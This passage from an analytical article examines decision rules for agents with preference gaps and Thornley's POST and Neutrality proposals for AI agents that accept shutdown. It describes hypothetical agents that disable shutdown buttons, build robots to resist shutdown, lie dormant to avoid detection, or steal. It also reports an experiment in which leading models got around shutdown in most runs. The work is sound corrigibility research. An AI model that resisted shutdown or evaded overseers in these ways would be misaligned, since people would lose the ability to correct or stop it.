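Petersen's reply, that an agent offered the same menu again might pick differently, holds even for foreseen choices if the menu is exactly the same. Kay may take seven days one year and the course the next. But someone who was indifferent between them could do the same, so this behaviour doesn't reveal a gap. To distinguish a gap from indifference, an observer would want to see Kay choose six days over the course on one occasion and the course over seven days on another. If she foresees both choices and the points add up,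 DSM forbids that combination, because it is dominated by taking the seven days and the course.

Wentworth later restated his question in terms of offers that an agent must pay to accept. An agent might pay to move from six days of holiday to seven, or from the course to the course with paints, yet refuse to pay to switch between holidays and courses in either direction. Offers across enough different pairs would then show a gap, since indifference in every case would imply indifference between six days and seven. He asked whether a capable DSM agent could have such a *revealed* gap without limits on its abilities or its surroundings. This matters for proposals in which an agent must not pay to influence its own shutdown.

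DSM does not produce this behaviour by itself. It permits Kay to pay a dollar to exchange the course for six days, as long as she hasn't turned down something better. Petersen agreed that arbitrary choice was not what such proposals needed, and said he used it only to test for gaps in an agent without further requirements. He thought the trammelling results were grounds for optimism, but had not yet characterised an agent that combined DSM with those requirements.

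In some trees, DSM even requires the agent to move between kinds of option. Another commenter raised the sweetening tree, and Petersen answered that the agent may end up with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory. The commenter pointed out that the first step is still forced, because Kay must accept the course despite her preference gap between it and six days. If she starts with the course instead, she has no reason to move.

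I think the commenter is right about the step and Petersen is right about the results. No gap between permissible results has closed, because six days were worse than seven from the start. But a definition based only on final results leaves out the gap the agent had to cross on the way. Anyone who cares about those intermediate steps needs a further condition, either on the agent's preferences over whole histories or on its choices.

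The same commenter suspected that a DSM agent avoids losses only by acting like a committee whose members bargain. *Why Not Subagents?* predicts that such bargaining will tend to complete an agent's preferences. Petersen replied that Proposition 9 always leaves some pair X and Y between which the agent may choose freely. The agent might always pick X, always pick Y or alternate, which doesn't look like two members dividing up the choices. The reply works for gaps between options that are the best of their class, but it doesn't cover the other gaps, such as those that close one after another in Kay's four years of holidays.

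Each choice shows only one permissible option, so it is hard to observe everything an agent is permitted to choose. To separate strict preference, indifference and indecision, an experiment reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people select more than one option in choices without risk. Letting people name every option they would accept comes closer to Petersen's notion of permissibility than watching them pick one. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro study observers who cannot choose the menus. They find that testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard when the preference may be incomplete.

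## Use in designs for agents that accept shutdown

Petersen wrote his 2023 post partly to defend Elliott Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps in designing AI agents that accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley aims for agents that shut down when people want them to and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This is difficult because most goals give a capable agent a reason to care when it is shut down. An agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, and one that would do better by stopping early has a reason to press the button itself.

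Soares and colleagues (2015) and Thornley (2024) proved theorems showing that agents with complete preferences will often have reason to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. Such an agent has no reason to interfere only if it is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, and any slight improvement to either would end that indifference. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a preference gap, which is a lack of preference that survives small improvements to either option. Thornley therefore proposes agents with preference gaps between lives of different lengths.

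### Preferences between lives of equal length

The central condition in Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) is POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is roughly the whole life of an agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. If it cares about its user's bank balance, it prefers a two-step life that earns $3 to one that earns $2. But it has no preference between either of these and a three-step life, whether that life earns nothing or a million dollars. Kay would give up the painting course for a long enough holiday, but no sum of money would make the POST-agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another.

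Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered just the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Trainers can therefore reward a lack of preference between trajectory lengths, because they only need to get the agent to choose between the lengths at random.

A deployed agent rarely knows how long it will run, so its options are lotteries over trajectories. Thornley extends POST to lotteries by letting the agent have preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. Those probabilities can differ, so an option with a 1% chance of early shutdown and one with a 99% chance still count as same-length.

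He argues that a competent agent always faces options of this kind. If it assigned zero probability to some length after one of its actions, no later evidence could raise that probability. It would also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length came about and gain nothing otherwise.

POST alone does not tell the agent what to do with such lotteries, so Thornley needs a second principle. The 2023 version was Timestep Near-Dominance, a similar condition later appeared as Timestep Dominance, and the 2025 version is *Neutrality*. Under Neutrality, if the agent weakly prefers one of two same-length lotteries given every possible length, and strictly prefers it given at least one, the agent always chooses that lottery.

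Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| Option | Chance of one-step life | Paperclips in that case | Chance of two-step life | Paperclips in that case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown gives the agent one more paperclip whether its life is short or long. Resisting almost always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so some way of allowing shutdown will almost always be better than resisting at one length of life and no worse at any other.

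Thornley derives Neutrality from the extension of POST to lotteries and a further principle about paying to change probabilities. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. If the seller offers to bias the spin for a dollar, you refuse, because you would be paying to shift probability between things you don't rank. Thornley expects training to produce the same disposition in AI agents. If a coffee-fetching agent bribed the barista to hand over the left of two identical cups, it would waste its user's money, and its trainers would correct it.

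Thornley describes Petersen's own unpublished derivation, which starts from POST and a principle about comparability classes, the groups of mutually comparable prospects that Petersen used for his bound on trammelling. The principle is roughly that the agent prefers one lottery to another overall if it weakly prefers that lottery given each class and strictly prefers it given some class.

Neutrality doesn't rank two options when one is better for a short life and the other for a long one. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now or $3 later, with a small chance of shutdown in between. *Neutrality+* settles such cases by adding up the agent's utility at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. If a dollar counts the same at every length, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 across the short and long lives and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits for the $3. Thornley compares such agents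 to a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment. She still saves for the future, but she sees no point in paying for protection.

### What DSM adds to the proposal

Thornley has to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be competent. If the gaps led it into dominated plans, it might notice this and fill them in advance, and it would then care about shutdown again. Thornley answers that the agent can choose resolutely. Some philosophers call resolute choice irrational, but he thinks this matters little to an engineer, who only needs an agent that can choose that way. He also refers readers to other replies, including Petersen's post. When outcomes are certain, DSM keeps the agent from pursuing dominated plans without holding it to one plan.

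Thornley also needs the gaps to last. Petersen's bound on trammelling fits a POST-agent better than it fits Kay, whose preferences don't divide neatly into comparability classes. If a POST-agent can rank all trajectories of the same length, the trajectories of each length form a class. The best trajectory of each length then stays permissible however many surprise choices the agent meets, as long as the tree has no chance nodes.

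DSM fits these agents much less well once they are deployed. Thornley writes that POST-agents' preferences are complete in deployment, because all their options are then same-length lotteries, which Neutrality+ ranks completely. A deployed agent's options therefore all belong to one comparability class, and for a single class Petersen's bound guarantees only that something remains permissible. DSM's tie-breaker, clause (b), can then only choose between options that the agent ranks as equal. The preference gaps still affect deployed agents indirectly, since trainers instil them using choices between trajectories of different lengths, and the agents later disregard the odds of each length.

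### A gap does not forbid resistance

Petersen explained the link to Thornley's principle in the comments on his post. If several trajectories are permissible, the agent prefers none of them to another, so it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to another. If only one were permissible, the agent would dislike any shift away from it and would have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

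This explains why the agent needn't give up paperclips to change the odds of shutdown, but not why it must refuse to. A preferential gap that remains when one option is improved can also remain when that option is made worse. We can see this by ranking the paperclip agent's options with a set of functions, as Petersen does for trees with chance nodes. Suppose each function values a life at its number of paperclips, plus k if the agent survives to the second step, where k varies between functions and may be any positive or negative number. These functions satisfy POST because, for any short life and any long one, some functions favour the short life and others favour the long one.

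Allowing shutdown is then worth 1.2 + 0.1k on average, and resisting is worth 1.8 + 0.9k, so allowing is better only if k is below −0.75. The agent's utility functions disagree about which option is better, so it has a preferential gap between them, and DSM permits it to resist. Raising the cost of resisting doesn't help, because a large enough k always justifies it.

Neutrality therefore has to replace this way of ranking lotteries. The two approaches also have conflicting axioms. Thornley derives the preferences over lotteries partly from Negative Dominance, which Petersen's ranking violates. Petersen's ranking satisfies the independence axiom, which Thornley shows neutral agents violate. DSM can work with any consistent ranking, but Petersen's theorems about chance events assume that a plan's value is a probability-weighted average. A neutral agent ignores some of those probabilities,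 so the theorems don't cover it.

### Locking in a plan

Wentworth worries that a DSM agent acts as though its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. This matters most for shutdown, because the agent might pick a plan in which the shutdown button stays unpressed and then stop its operators from pressing it, or pick a plan in which the button gets pressed and then make sure that happens.

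This can happen in a small decision tree without chance events. An agent that earns money for its user first chooses between two jobs. The first job earns $2 and ends with shutdown after step 2. The second earns $1 by the end of step 2, when an operator tries to press the shutdown button. The agent can allow this or disable the button, and if the button is disabled, the agent runs for a third step.

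| Plan | Length | Earnings | Permissible at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 2 | $2 | Yes |
| Second job, allow shutdown | 2 | $1 | No: the first job is better |
| Second job, disable the button | 3 | $3 | Yes |

If the agent takes the second job, clause (b) forbids it to allow shutdown, because that plan was impermissible when the first job was available. So it must disable the button, under the same rule that stops Kay from losing a day at the beach. Without clause (b), the agent would choose at random, which is hardly better.

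The same tree raises a problem for Thornley's behavioural definition of preference. As with Kay's refusal of the five days, an observer who saw only the agent's choice at the last node would mistake its preferential gap for a preference, in this case for the longer life.

Petersen agreed that having several permissible options is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. Thornley's other requirements determine what the agent does about the shutdown button. Petersen had not yet worked out how DSM combines with them, so he could not say definitely how such an agent would behave.

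Neutrality removes the problem in this tree if the agent is uncertain how its actions will turn out. Suppose the operator may fail to press the button even if the agent does nothing, and may succeed even if the agent tries to disable it. Either action can then lead to either length. If disabling the button also costs a few cents, and nothing else differs, allowing shutdown is better at each length, so clause (a) rules out disabling and clause (b) never applies.

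Lock-in can still return through a chance event that the agent foresees. Thornley calls this managing the news, after a problem that Soares and colleagues raised. In his example, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps and sees the result of a coin toss during the first. After a bad result, it earns nothing in step 3 and then shuts down. After a good result, it has an 80% chance of shutdown before step 3, but earns $3 in that step if it is still running. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown after a good result, which reduces the chance of shutdown from 80% to 20%.

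Neutrality+ favours the robot because resisting shutdown after a good result puts more of the good results among the three-step lives, which raises the average for those lives. The agent ignores that three-step lives have also become more likely. The table adds a third plan, in which the agent itself resists shutdown, spending ten cents to do so in step 2.

| Plan | Total for a two-step life | Average total for a three-step life | Sum |
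|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Robot resists after a good result | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Agent resists after a good result | $1.90 | $3.29 | $5.19 |

Once the good result is in, the agent no longer wants to resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it gets a further $1 or $4, depending on how long it runs. Resisting would reduce these amounts to $0.90 and $3.90.

The agent's behavior now depends on how it chooses over time. A resolute agent with no robot carries out its plan and resists. An agent that replans with DSM allows shutdown, because clause (a) rules out resisting under its current preferences. An agent that plans backward foresees that it won't resist, so it has a reason to build the robot, and under Neutrality+ it would pay up to about 41 cents in step 1.

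Thornley replies that managing the news requires the agent to bind itself in advance. An agent that can't do this won't resist shutdown, whatever the news. Binding itself also takes resources, and if it takes enough of them, a neutral agent prefers to spend them on its goals. This is a fair reply about robots. But Thornley's own defence against money pumps is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, and an agent that sticks to all its plans can bind itself using almost no resources. For shutdown, DSM looks safer than resolute choice, since it lets the agent abandon a plan to resist.

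Under DSM, the neutral agent's plan before the toss still conflicts with its choice afterwards. The conflict comes from its attitude to probabilities, not from a tie that clause (b) could break. Gustafsson describes money pumps against agents that violate independence, and Thornley considers the worry that a neutral agent might change its own preferences to escape them. He expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive. A neutral agent would also make them in whatever way used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice easily.

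Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also discusses backward induction, which it lists as one of six assumptions behind Thornley's 2024 theorem. Under that theorem, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad notes that some writers reject backward induction as a principle for choosing over time, but he doesn't challenge it. He objects instead that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may come to want shutdown. He compares this to his dog, which would like to eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

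### A detour through the pressed state

The commenter who raised the sweetening tree with Petersen had shutdown in mind. In this version, a running agent has A. It can trade A for B, a state in which the shutdown button is pressed, and later trade B for A+, a better running state. The commenter imagined an agent that arranges to reactivate itself under more favourable conditions, then lies dormant for a while to avoid detection.

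Here DSM forces the agent to take a step into the pressed state. Petersen answered that the agent has no reason to shift probability from B to A+ or back, but the commenter objected that the agent still acts to change whether the button is pressed. More generally, the commenter suspected that an agent that starts out running would take whatever steps lead to the best running state it can foresee, including steps that prevent anyone from pressing the button. Petersen thought shutdown was an unhelpful setting for such examples, because Thornley's proposal includes several further requirements.

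The implications of POST here depend on what counts as the end of the agent's life. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. If the agent's life ends with that signal, B is an end point, so the agent can't reach A+ through a later trade. The agent then has a preferential gap between A and B, and DSM doesn't require it to take the first step.

If the agent is only dormant and has received no shutdown signal, A and A+ can be lives of the same length, one of which includes a pause. The agent prefers A+, and its preferential gaps don't affect the choice. Neutrality keeps it from giving something up to go dormant merely to delay the signal, but not from going dormant when that earns it more at every length.

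Thornley accepts a similar limit. A neutral agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. He calls this accidental resistance and suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. That would help less with the commenter's agent, which hides on purpose.

### Training agents to randomise

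Thornley and four coauthors first tested the training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), with simple agents that move around a grid. The agents get less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and they can't observe or remember which lengths they chose before. Varying the length earns them more reward, but without memory they can't do this by alternating between lengths, so they have to randomise. Thornley reports that the method worked well in this setting.

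In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) extend the work to new reinforcement-learning agents and to language models. Thorstad describes the grid experiments. An agent moves one square at a time and collects coins, and it can step on a button that lengthens the game. Two scores measure its behaviour:

- *Neutrality*, here a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47.
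- *Usefulness*, the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its game, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

These experiments don't test DSM. A Usefulness score near 1 does mean an agent rarely ends up with a dominated trajectory, since a trajectory is dominated only if another of the same length collects more coins. DSM is supposed to ensure the same result. But the agents are rewarded for collecting coins, so they could avoid dominated trajectories by learning good routes, without keeping track of what was permissible earlier.

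A test of clause (b) would compare two agents facing the same choice between a short game and a long one. One agent starts at this choice, and the other reaches it after passing up a better short game. DSM predicts that the first agent randomises and the second always takes the long game. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, and a test of clause (b) would have to vary the agent's history while keeping its remaining options the same.

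Researchers also disagree about how much today's systems need such training. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, and that a single study of a harmless task is weak evidence about resistance in a catastrophe.

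### The price of not caring about length

Thorstad mainly objects that POST-agents perform worse than ordinary agents. In one of his grids, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent randomises between the short and the long game. If the long game offered a hundred coins and the short game one, the ordinary agent would collect a hundred and the neutral agent about fifty on average. Both would get the maximum Usefulness score, because that measure compares agents only within games of the same length. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

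An agent that compares lotteries in line with Neutrality can also choose options that earn much less on average. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 99% chance of running on and earning another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it can earn the $100. Stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals, even though working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3.

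Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft. Only POST has to be right on the first attempt, and he thinks it is much simpler to train than a full set of human values. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes, reasoning that he will be richer whether or not he goes to jail. The taxpayer's mistake is to ignore how his choice affects the odds of jail. Thornley considers a similar case and denies that the agent makes this mistake, because the taxpayer prefers freedom without the money to jail with it, whereas a POST-agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one.

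The two therefore agree about how the agent behaves but disagree about whether to build one with those preferences. DSM doesn't help with this choice, because it protects an agent from losses by the agent's own standards, and the thief has lost nothing by those standards.

### Whether complete preferences would do as well

A critic on LessWrong questioned the need for gaps. He argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one can construct a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, which will often be simpler and more natural. Anyone who can build an agent that follows DSM can therefore just as easily build one that doesn't need such a rule. He also argued that if DSM works without any disadvantage, a powerful agent that follows it will tend to get what it wants, which may not be what people want.

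The last point is correct, and Thornley's paperclip agent illustrates it, since he claims only that such an agent would let people turn it off. The rest of the objection depends on what the agent with complete preferences is for. If it only has to be as powerful as an agent with preferential gaps, the critic may well be right, because DSM is designed to let an agent with gaps do as well as one without them. If it also has to accept shutdown, the theorems of Soares and Thornley are an obstacle, at least for agents that satisfy the theorems' other conditions. The critic partly concedes this by calling DSM a promising avenue for anyone who needs an agent with unnatural preferences, such as total indifference to being shut down.

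The objection applies better to Thornley's later work. If a deployed POST-agent ranks all its options completely, one could ask why trainers should not aim for that ranking directly. He mentions earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman that give the agent a utility function that makes it behave as though it will never be shut down. In his view, such agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and they would invest for the long term even when shutdown was imminent. These proposals also did not include a method for training the agent to have the utility function, whereas his includes one that has worked in simple settings.

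On this reply, preferential gaps are worth having because a trainer can produce them by rewarding random choice between trajectories of different lengths. The grid experiments support this claim only for small problems. Critics could answer the reply by training an agent with complete preferences to accept shutdown just as reliably and with fewer drawbacks.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a design that doesn't need preferential gaps between shutting down and continuing to run. Their agent learns its user's preferences and gives her instruction about shutdown absolute priority over the task. If she says "shut down", no gain on the task can make up for evading the instruction. If she says "don't shut down", staying on has the same priority. The incomplete preferences in their argument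 are the human's. Someone who must always pick one of two answers, even when she can't compare them, may pick differently the next time, and the agent will conclude that she is irrational.

An agent like this strictly prefers obeying to evading, so it has no preferential gap between the two for DSM to preserve. But it has to recognise what counts as evading. Thornley doubts that training can reliably teach this, because it depends on complicated human preferences. For example, manipulating a user into leaving the agent on counts as evading, but persuading her by serving her well does not. Benavoli and colleagues themselves say that the dependence on the user's instruction is simple to describe but hard to learn from preference data.
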